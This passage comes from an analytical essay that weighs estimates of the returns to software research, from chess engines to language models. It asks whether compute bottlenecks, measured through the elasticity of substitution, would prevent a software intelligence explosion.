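All four medians are above one. Epoch AI describes this result as not statistically significant. That is right for three fields, whose intervals extend well below one, but the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one.

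However, the SAT figure, the highest of the four, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time, which nobody had measured, from a 2020 paper by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. That paper found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solving as better hardware had. Since hardware doubles in efficiency about every two years under Moore's law, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms did too. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that this inference is wrong.

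### What a single data point can do

A single growth rate cannot determine the three unknown parameters of the Jones model, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of parameter values, then raised the probability of combinations that predicted the observed growth well and lowered the probability of the others.

The prior for both λ and β was a half-Cauchy distribution, which covers only positive numbers, has a median of one and gives unusually high probability to extreme values. Each parameter has a 90 per cent chance of being between 0.08 and 12.7. Because λ and β have the same prior, λ is as likely to be larger than β as smaller, so the prior gives r a 50 per cent chance of exceeding one. The prior's 90 per cent interval for r runs from 0.027 to 37.5, which would include the value for almost any field.

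In computer vision, efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year and the number of authors by 0.64. Under steady growth, efficiency should grow λ/β times as fast as the number of authors. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.35 and a λ of two with a β of 1.4 fit these figures about equally well, because both give a ratio of about 1.4. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.4 fits badly, since it implies efficiency growth of only 0.23 log points a year. The update therefore favours a band of combinations with similar ratios, but hardly changes their probabilities relative to one another.

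After the update, the 90 per cent interval in computer vision runs from 0.22 to 4.05 for β and from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ. The top of each interval is about 20 times the bottom. For r, the ratio of the two parameters, the top is only about three times the bottom.

The prior causes more of this narrowing than it may seem to. A single growth rate is evidence about r only if the field was growing at roughly its steady rate, because a field with a low r can also improve quickly for a while if its early gains are easy, as happened with Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior for the overall pace, θ, that makes steady growth in both input and output the typical outcome, because many fields have grown that way. They acknowledge that this choice matters a great deal when there is only one observation. If a field progressed more slowly than the prior implies, the update tends to lower r, because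 diminishing returns would explain the slower progress. In all four fields the median is below the simple ratio. In linear programming, the ratio is 1.51 and the median is 1.08.

Computer vision has the narrowest interval, mainly because its author count grew about 600-fold in ten years, while the other three counts grew only four- to sixfold, and a large change in input leaves less room for other explanations. But the interval is narrow partly because of how the database sorts papers. The count draws only on papers classed under both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), and few people worked on that combination in 2012. Many of the apparent newcomers may have been vision researchers who had switched methods. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have given a higher and less certain r.

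One data point is also not enough to check whether the model fits, because almost any model of research is compatible with a single average growth rate. The Jones model could have failed to fit Stockfish's 255 measurements. Erdil and colleagues stress that their intervals assume the model is right and understate the real uncertainty.

### Better data or a closer field?

Erdil and colleagues give more weight to chess than to the other four fields because its data are the best. On that basis, software returns are probably slightly below one. Someone who gave most weight to computer vision, which is itself a branch of AI, would conclude they are probably above one.

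An estimate of r for chess can be wrong about AI because the chess figure is inaccurate or because AI differs from chess, and better data reduce only the first error. The central estimates for the five software fields range from 0.83 to 3.54, and a typical one differs from their average by a factor of about 1.7. If that spread reflects real differences between fields, even a perfect measurement for chess would leave an error of about that size when applied to AI. The chess estimate's standard error of 18 per cent would raise the total error only to a factor of about 1.8, so the precision of the chess data, which is the reason for preferring them, would make very little difference.

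The spread could instead come mostly from bad data. All software might have an r near one, with the other four estimates differing because of poor author counts and a borrowed growth rate. In that case, it would be right to prefer the estimate for chess, the best-measured field, as a guide to all of them. Five estimates are too few to tell which explanation is correct, though the much larger differences in r between chips, crops and the whole economy suggest that it does vary between technologies.

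Chess programming differs from AI research in ways that could affect r. An engine has one task and one score, and a volunteer's computer can test a patch with a batch of fast games. AI researchers want improvement on many tasks, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. But chess programming, like much of AI, has moved from rules that experts wrote by hand to neural networks trained on data.

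Computer vision is closer to AI research in its methods, but its data are less relevant to the feedback loop. The loop depends on how much compute a finished system needs to run, while the vision data measure how much compute is needed to train one. The reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI notes this mismatch in both cases and says the threshold of one does not strictly apply to them. Chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming are less like AI research, but their data measure how efficiently the finished software runs.

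Efficiency figures for AI in general are also in doubt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gains may come from better training data, and that many of the rest may come from a few inventions that save more computing power as models get larger. If so, the number of people publishing papers about algorithms would be the wrong measure of the effort behind much of the progress. Stockfish is a small example of the same dependence on scale, because its gains differ between ten-second and one-minute games.

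Neither the vision estimate nor the chess estimate deserves most of the weight. The vision estimate relies on one growth rate, a narrow author count and the wrong kind of efficiency. The chess estimate depends on an exchange rate, and a different rate could by itself move r across the threshold of one. Together, the five estimates suggest that returns in software are well above those in the US economy as a whole, but they are only weak evidence about whether returns to AI research exceed one.

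Later papers take different numbers from the same study. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the most detailed study of the returns to software research so far and cites the 0.83 for chess. The paper concludes that accelerating growth remains plausible and that people should prepare for it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the study as finding returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software and uses that as its default. That default is based on the same sources as the chess figure, weighted differently. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

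### Counting the same evidence twice

Erdil and colleagues also warn that anyone using Bayesian methods on data this scarce should keep beliefs that came from the data out of the prior, because the data would otherwise influence the result twice. They call this a "double update".

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that r exceeds one, and that the rapid progress in computer vision is three times as probable if it does as if it does not. This evidence raises the odds to three to one, a probability of 75 per cent. Now suppose the researcher started at 75 per cent because they had already read about that progress. Updating on it again would count the same evidence twice and raise the odds to nine to one, or 90 per cent.

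The mistake is hard to notice because almost everyone who studies AI knows how quickly it has improved. Their feeling that returns in software must be high may come from general knowledge of how research works, or from years of watching the same graphs that will be used as data. To guard against this, Erdil and colleagues recommend a broad prior such as the half-Cauchy. They make an exception for someone with good independent reasons for a narrower prior, but suggest that even this person might start with the broad one and add those reasons explicitly as separate evidence.

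Published estimates can also lead to double counting. The default of 1.25 in *GATE* already reflects the results for computer vision and chess. A forecaster who adopts it as a prior and then updates on the vision estimate of 1.44 uses the vision data twice, even if the two numbers come from different publications.

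## What does the record of AI research itself show?

Nobody has a daily record of progress in language models like the Fishtest record for chess. Researchers have estimated the average rate at which the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen, and have roughly counted the effort behind that fall. Most estimates of r for AI divide the rate of that fall by the growth rate of effort. The results range from about 0.1 to 5, depending on which pair of rates is used.

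### Counting papers

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues to three branches of AI. They measured research input by the number of papers in the OpenAlex database. For language models, they counted papers classed under both natural language processing and deep learning. Counting papers gives more weight to productive researchers than counting people does.

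The median r for language models is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The median for reinforcement learning is also above one, but lower than for language models.

The language-model result is the strongest direct evidence that r exceeds one, because its whole interval lies above one. But the interval depends on treating the number of papers as the true research input, and an error in that assumption would shift the whole interval. Erdil and colleagues obtained 1.44 for vision by counting authors in the same database, so even closely related counts lead to somewhat different estimates. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that papers are a good proxy, since much of AI research consists of people training models, which a paper count does not measure directly.

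### Counting staff and computing power

Their second estimate for language models uses the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It treats research as the product of staff (L) and computing power for experiments (K). If software efficiency grows at a constant rate, the shortcut from the Jones model becomes

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which research input rises when computing power rises by 1 per cent. The denominator is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs.

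OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3-fold, and its spending on computing power grew by 1.3 log points, or about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill base ε on the share of research spending that goes on computing power, because in a competitive market each input's share of the budget should match its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so the share was 59 per cent. It rises to about 75 per cent if the calculation counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. They take the midpoint, 0.67. They put efficiency growth at 1.1 log points a year, which means the computing power needed to train a model of fixed quality falls to a third every year.

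Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

One essay supports estimates of r for language models of both 1.89 and 0.96. Both rely on published rates of improvement in training efficiency, so the difference must come mainly from the measure of research input. By the simple ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, an r of 1.89 corresponds to papers increasing by about 0.6 log points a year, half the growth rate of OpenAI's inputs.

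The next table keeps efficiency growth at 1.1 and changes only the research input. The whole-sector figure of about 23 per cent annual growth in research and engineering staff comes from Tadepalli. The alternative rates for computing power come from Epoch AI, which reported in late 2026 that spending on it was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The last row allows for cheaper chips, since each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

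| Research input | Growth, log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff alone | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and computing, with spending up threefold a year | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Staff and computing, with spending up 3.7-fold (the original estimate) | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff and computing, with spending up fourfold | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| The original estimate, adjusted for cheaper chips | 1.33 | 0.83 |

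Modest revisions to the estimated growth of computing power can move r above or below one. The compute share matters less: raising it from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93. Leaving computing power out of the denominator raises r to about 1.3. Whether it belongs there depends on how research works when hardware stops growing, and that question concerns the threshold for r as much as its measurement.

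The first row is an extreme case, because most engineers in the sector do not work on making the leading models more efficient. OpenAI's payroll has the opposite problem, because a company that has just acquired hundreds of millions of users hires salespeople and support staff as well as researchers. If sales and support jobs grew faster than research jobs, 0.85 is too high and r is higher than the table shows.

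### A range of one to four

Forethought puts r at roughly 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware. Most of its evidence comes from the software estimates by Erdil and colleagues. It considers their figure for computer vision, 1.4, the most relevant to AI and gives less weight to their figures for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming.

Forethought's one new estimate is for algorithms in general. A study of many families of algorithms found that the median family became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. To measure research input, Forethought uses the number of programming jobs in the United States, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the numbers of bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science, which rose about 25-fold and 20-fold. All three grew by around 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

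This is the weakest figure in the set, and Forethought warns readers not to rely on it. Most programmers never try to improve an algorithm, and if the number of people who do had grown by 14 per cent a year instead of 7, r would be 2. The range of 1 to 4 also includes an upward adjustment, based on judgement, for kinds of progress that efficiency data don't measure. The estimate therefore adds little independent evidence to those for chess and other software.

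### Measuring efficiency

The numerator is as uncertain as the denominator. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient at a fixed task.

The oldest of the four, *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), estimates how quickly the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed accuracy fell on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The requirement halved every nine months, or 0.92 log points a year, though the 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months. Erdil and colleagues had already used this rate in their estimate of r for vision.

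*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 0.99 log points a year. The estimate is inferred from published results for models that differed in size, data and design, so a statistical model had to separate the effect of later methods from the effect of more computing power.

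In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They retrained older designs with and without particular inventions, measured how much computing power each saved, and extrapolated the savings to the scale of the leading models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that save proportionally more as models get larger. Changes that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or 0.09 log points a year over the 11 years.

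The gain from a new design can depend on scale because two designs can benefit from extra computing power at different rates. For example, a new design might need half as much computing power as the old one when both are small, with an advantage that doubles for every tenfold increase in scale. At a million times the scale, it would need 1/128 as much. A researcher would therefore measure a twofold gain from the invention on small models and a 128-fold gain on the largest. The main real example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced older networks that read text one word at a time.

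The rate of progress in this study therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. The 0.09 figure reflects how much the inventions helped someone whose models stayed small. At the largest scale, the full 6,930-fold gain equals 0.80 log points a year, close to the other estimates. A software intelligence explosion would start with a lot of hardware, so 0.80 seems more relevant. But if most of a decade's gain came from one invention, the average rate is a poor guide to the next decade. Researchers also might not have found the transformer, or noticed how good it was, if their computing power had not been growing.

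All of these studies measure the cost of training a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on the cost of running one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models from the current and historical prices companies charged to run them on standard tests. It separates the fall in price into cheaper hardware, which contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better software. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, better software lowered the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.22 a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75), or 1.17 log points.

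However, prices reflect more than efficiency. Unadjusted prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A company can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for instance by training a small model for longer or on the outputs of a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one or two orders of magnitude of extra training computation cut running costs by about one order of magnitude. Correcting for hardware prices does not remove this effect, so part of the 1.17 may reflect computation moved from running models to training them.

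### What the four rates imply

Tadepalli divides the efficiency rate by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 log points a year. This is the average of Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 for OpenAI and an estimate of 0.88 for AI laboratories in general. The table shows each of the four efficiency rates divided by 0.86, and also includes the full gain from the retraining experiments.

| What was measured | Period | Efficiency growth, log points a year | r |
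|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models, gains independent of scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Training language models, all gains in the same experiments | 2012–2023 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Training image-recognition programs | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, from published results | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Running open-weight language models | April 2024–November 2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

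Tadepalli combines the four estimates by giving half the weight to the running-cost estimate, because it measures the right quantity, and a sixth to each of the others. The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, which makes r about 1.07. Simulations that vary both growth rates within their ranges give a 95 per cent interval for r from 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeds one in 56 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli calls this ratio the efficiency returns, to distinguish it from a second condition about which research tasks AI can do.

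The estimate of 1.07 depends on choices that the data cannot determine. Equal weights would lower it to 0.92. A geometric average with Tadepalli's own weights, a natural choice for rates that differ by a factor of 13, would give 0.83. Replacing the 0.09 with the 0.80 from the same experiments would raise the 1.07 to about 1.21.

The interval is also too narrow. Its width comes from averaging the uncertainties reported in each source, so disagreement between the sources does not widen it. The resulting 95 per cent range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, which excludes one of the averaged estimates, 0.09. One could instead treat each weight as the probability that its source is right. By a rough calculation, the probability that r exceeds one would then be about 57 per cent, almost the same as before, but a sixth of the probability would lie around 0.1. This would greatly change the estimate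 of how quickly progress might stall.

Some newer estimates of efficiency growth are higher than all four. In work on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate progress in algorithms at 1.27 log points a year, with an interval from 0.67 to 3.61. Dividing 1.27 by 0.86 gives an r of about 1.5. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows 1.39 log points a year, which gives an r of 1.6.

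*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many tests on a single scale of capability, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. According to Tadepalli, the paper attributes 0.30 units of the yearly gain on this scale to software and 0.27 to computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 log points. If that growth produced the 0.27 units, the software gain was worth about 1.7 log points a year, and r would be about 1.9.

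These higher estimates include more than the cost of a fixed task. If a new training method lets a model solve problems no earlier model could solve, the model's score on the capability scale rises, but the cost of tasks that earlier models could do stays the same. It's reasonable to count such gains, since a more capable AI researcher is worth more. But the feedback loop in the Jones model depends on the number of researchers, and no one knows how many ordinary researchers a better one replaces.

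### The direction of the errors

Much of the research behind a model happens outside the company or field that researchers count. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, and this idea owes much to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves out that work, just as OpenAI's payroll leaves out the academic research OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think the omission probably makes the estimate of r too low, because staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. For Stockfish, the omission made the estimate too high if outside help grew faster than the number of tests, which seems possible.

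The error could be large. Suppose that half the effort behind better language models came from laboratories growing at 0.86 log points a year and half from a wider field growing at 0.21. Total effort would be growing at about 0.53, and Tadepalli's efficiency rate would imply an r of 1.7 instead of 1.07. But methods invented elsewhere may not work at the scale of the leading models, in which case the outside effort matters less. The direction of the error is less clear for paper counts. The number of authors in computer vision grew by 0.64 log points a year, about as fast as the number of language papers seems to have grown, so adding vision papers might hardly change r.

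Paper counts also miss discoveries that companies keep secret, so if secrecy has increased, the counts understate the growth in effort and r comes out too high. If researchers now write more papers for the same amount of work, the counts overstate that growth and r comes out too low. Growth is also overstated when researchers switch to deep learning from other methods, as in the count of vision authors.

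Better training data probably makes r look higher than it is. Efficiency estimates usually attribute to software every gain that doesn't come from computing power, including gains from cleaner text, expert-written examples or larger collections of problems. Companies buy much of this material, and the people who produce it are not counted as research staff. If half of the 0.99 log points in language models came from data, dividing only the other half by 0.86 would lower r from 1.15 to 0.58. Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could lower their confidence in a software intelligence explosion, but they note that AI systems can filter data, check answers and write new problems. To the extent that AI systems can do this on fixed hardware, the gains from data belong in the loop.

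The assumption of constant progress can bias r in either direction, and the Jones model shows which. The growth rate of efficiency changes at a rate of

λ · g_I − β · g_A

If progress is speeding up, λ/β is larger than g_A/g_I, so the simple ratio understates r. If progress is slowing down, the ratio overstates r, as it did for Stockfish. The size of the error depends on β. Suppose β is 0.5, efficiency is growing at 0.92 and input is growing at 0.86. If efficiency's growth rate rose by 10 per cent a year, the true r would be about 1.3, compared with a ratio of 1.07.

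AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar change in several measures but warns that it may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify. Capability also depends on computing power, so a faster rise in scores does not prove that software efficiency is growing faster. If efficiency is growing faster, estimates that use the previous decade's average put the numerator too low.

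Mismatched periods add a further error. The laboratory staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the training studies begin in 2012 and the running-cost estimate covers only 19 months from April 2024. For image recognition, dividing the 0.92 log points of efficiency growth by 0.64, the growth in vision authors over the same years, gives an r of 1.44, while dividing by the 0.86 for laboratory staff after 2022 gives 1.07. The hiring boom that followed ChatGPT would also lower the ratio temporarily.

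Training efficiency is also an imperfect substitute for running efficiency. Ho and Whitfill point out that training efficiency has the same effect on the feedback loop only if a model trained with twice the computing power is worth twice as many researchers. Training and running efficiency can also improve at different rates. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements showing that the computing power needed to run image-recognition programs fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months, or grew by 0.55 log points a year. With author growth of 0.64, r for running these programs would be about 0.87, though the author count covers a longer period.

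Borrowed research, the hiring boom and the recent acceleration would all make ratios based on laboratory staff too low. Better data would make them too high, as would growth in computing power if it drove much of the progress. Each could change r by a third or more, so the estimates near one do not show that r is near one. The studies also share much of their data. For example, the nine-month halving time for vision underlies the 1.44 from Erdil and colleagues, Forethought's 1.4 and part of Tadepalli's 1.07, so together these provide less evidence than three independent estimates would.

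### Better measurements

Ho and Whitfill argue that we would learn little from further statistics on the existing record and more from experiments. One experiment would be to train models with every combination of old and new data and old and new algorithms, to measure how much each contributes. Another would be to assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare how many improvements they find. The retraining experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are of the first kind, and they revealed how strongly an efficiency gain depends on scale. This dependence also makes such experiments expensive, because testing an invention at the scale of the leading models takes enough computing power to train one. Few organisations outside the leading companies have that much.

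## Is one the right threshold?

The threshold of one assumes that research needs only researchers, and that doubling software efficiency has exactly the same effect as doubling their number. Both assumptions are doubtful. Testing a better training method requires training models with and without it, which takes computing power, and better software does not increase the supply of chips. It is also far from obvious that a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher can do the work of one good one.

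### Fixed chips, growing staff

Ho and Whitfill give a simple correction for computing power in the appendix to their essay. They combine the two inputs from their OpenAI estimate, computing power for experiments (K) and research labour (L), according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

I = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

Here ε is the compute share from the same estimate. In the past, K and L both grew. In a software intelligence explosion K stays fixed and only L grows, in proportion to software efficiency A. Research input is then proportional to A^(1−ε), and the Jones equation becomes

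growth rate of A = constant · A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if (1−ε)λ is larger than β, which is the same as

(1 − ε) · r > 1

With a compute share of two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26 per cent, so r has to exceed three. Dividing every estimate of r by three and keeping the threshold at one gives the same test. The 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, the 1.26 for computer vision becomes 0.42, and the 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and computing power becomes 0.32. Even the top of the interval for language models, 3.21, becomes only 1.07. For OpenAI's estimate to reach the threshold, software efficiency would have had to grow about 30-fold a year, rather than threefold as Ho and Whitfill assume.

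The corrected figures rule out acceleration, but not fast progress. If λ is one, a thousand times as many researchers would still make progress ten times as fast at first. With r at 1.89, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

Dividing by three is enough only when the denominator of r covers the whole research input. Ratios based on staff alone leave out the growth of computing power, so they need another correction first. Adding computing power to the denominator lowers the estimate based on OpenAI's staff from 1.29 to 0.96, and dividing by three then lowers it to 0.32. It is less clear whether estimates based on paper counts need both corrections. Dividing by three is enough if the number of papers follows total research effort, but if it follows only the number of researchers, the corrected value should be lower still, because computing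 power grew faster than staff.

The compute share is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's range of 59 to 75 per cent gives a corrected figure for language models of 0.77 at the low end of the range and 0.47 at the high end. The figure would exceed one only if the share were below 47 per cent. The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that this share is constant. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, computing power might matter much more than it does now, or much less.

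### Can researchers replace computing power?

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the Cobb-Douglas formula σ is exactly one. Whitfill and Wu use a more general formula that allows any positive value:

I = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. They derive a separate condition for explosive growth in each of three cases, rewritten here in the notation of the Jones model.

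| σ | Effect of adding AI researchers on fixed hardware | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour takes over from computing power, and research input grows in proportion to labour | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Research input grows, but more slowly than labour | (1−γ) · r > 1 |
| Below 1 | Research input approaches a ceiling set by computing power | β < 0 |

If σ is below one, adding AI researchers without adding compute eventually stops increasing research input. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress slows down. The exception is when β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If β is positive and σ is below one, no value of r is high enough to produce an explosion.

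Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises the cost of its research, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power should raise its computing power per employee by σ per cent. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace computing power and the threshold would stay at one.

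Their other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a tiny model may not reveal what works in a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. The number of experiments a company can afford is then

E = x · (computing power for research) / (computing power for training)

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. By this measure experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power anyway, as they would if researchers were of little use without experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate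 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations on subsets of the data and with other measures.

| Data and method | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
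|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This holds for the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the middle column is below one, where a ceiling applies. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is not statistically distinguishable from one. Calculating the price of computing power differently was enough to move the estimate between the most favourable condition and the least favourable.

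Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10 when they added the size of training runs to the calculation. It should not have changed if raw computing power were the right input, which is one reason to prefer the version with large experiments. But adding a variable to a model that is wrong in other ways can make an estimate worse, and the data for this version are especially weak. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The close statistical fit is not reassuring either, because training computing power is part of both the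 quantity they explain and the quantities they use to explain it. Chan and colleagues fairly describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

### How high is the ceiling?

A σ below one rules out endless acceleration, but the ceiling could be so high that nobody would notice it for years. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note. He wrote it some months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, in reply to researchers at Epoch AI who had taken a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing.

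Davidson calculates how much faster than today software could improve if AI labour were unlimited and computing power fixed. He assumes labour and computing power currently matter equally. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation with Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two thirds.

| σ | Maximum speed-up, equal shares | Maximum speed-up, compute share of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
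| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He reasons that they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and one. He derives this range from his judgement about the ceiling, and it depends on the equal shares. With a compute share of two thirds, a thirtyfold ceiling requires a σ of about 0.89.

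Davidson also gives reasons why figures from factories may not apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in the factory data typically varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. Factory data also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

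These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7, but weaker reasons to believe that σ is near one. Extrapolating by orders of magnitude is equally a problem for every value, and the one attempt to measure σ inside AI companies gave estimates both above and below his range.

Even if the ceiling is high, progress can stop accelerating well before reaching it. Progress accelerates only while r multiplied by labour's current share of the contribution exceeds one, and when σ is below one, that share falls as AI researchers multiply. With a σ of 0.83 and equal shares at the start, progress is about ten times as fast once research labour has grown a thousandfold, well under the ceiling of 32. But labour's share has by then fallen from a half to a fifth, so r would have to exceed five for progress to keep accelerating. With a σ of one, progress would be 32 times as fast at that point. Davidson regards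 the difference between the two cases as small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That figure seems high, since the gap is already threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold.

Davidson also writes that if σ is one, returns look comfortably high enough for an explosion. But with his equal shares, an explosion would require r to exceed two, and Forethought's range for r is one to four, so r may not be high enough. Ho and Whitfill also set σ to one and reach the opposite conclusion from Davidson.

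### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's most important argument is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress then multiplies both inputs, K and L, by A. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both inputs doubles research input whatever the value of σ. Research input would again be proportional to A, and the condition for acceleration would again be r > 1, even if researchers could not replace experiments at all.

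However, better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needed during the years used to estimate r, so research input grew faster than it would have from chips and staff alone. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, computing power grew by 1.3 log points a year and software efficiency by 1.1, so the capacity for experiments grew by 2.4. Total research input then grew by 0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.9 log points a year, and r is 1.1/1.9, or 0.58, instead of 0.96. With software counted this way, the threshold is one again, but r is well below it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the two methods always agree on whether progress would accelerate, and under both, efficiency would have had to grow about 30-fold a year for that to happen.

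If σ is below one, cheaper experiments turn an impossible condition into one that a high enough r could meet. They also help the estimates based on papers, because 1.89 is the right figure to compare with one if the number of papers reflects everything that goes into research, including those experiments.

For any of this to work, the improvements that let AI researchers run on less compute must also reduce the compute that experiments need. They may not, because experiments depend largely on training efficiency and AI researchers on running efficiency. Experiments must also be able to stay the same size. If they have to grow with the largest training runs, better software no longer helps, because it increases the capacity for experiments and the effective size of the runs they must imitate by the same factor. Chan and colleagues make this point in a note, and it follows from Whitfill and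 Wu's formula for E, in which efficiency cancels out.

Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which would make x rise in the formula. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of large experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If large experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it has not.

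The historical argument has some force, but it isn't conclusive. Ten years ago the field had few researchers, and this may have limited progress more than a lack of experiments did. If so, a shortage of experiments would have started to matter only recently. Over the same decade, researchers also got better at extrapolating from small training runs by fitting curves to the results, and nobody knows whether that improvement can continue.

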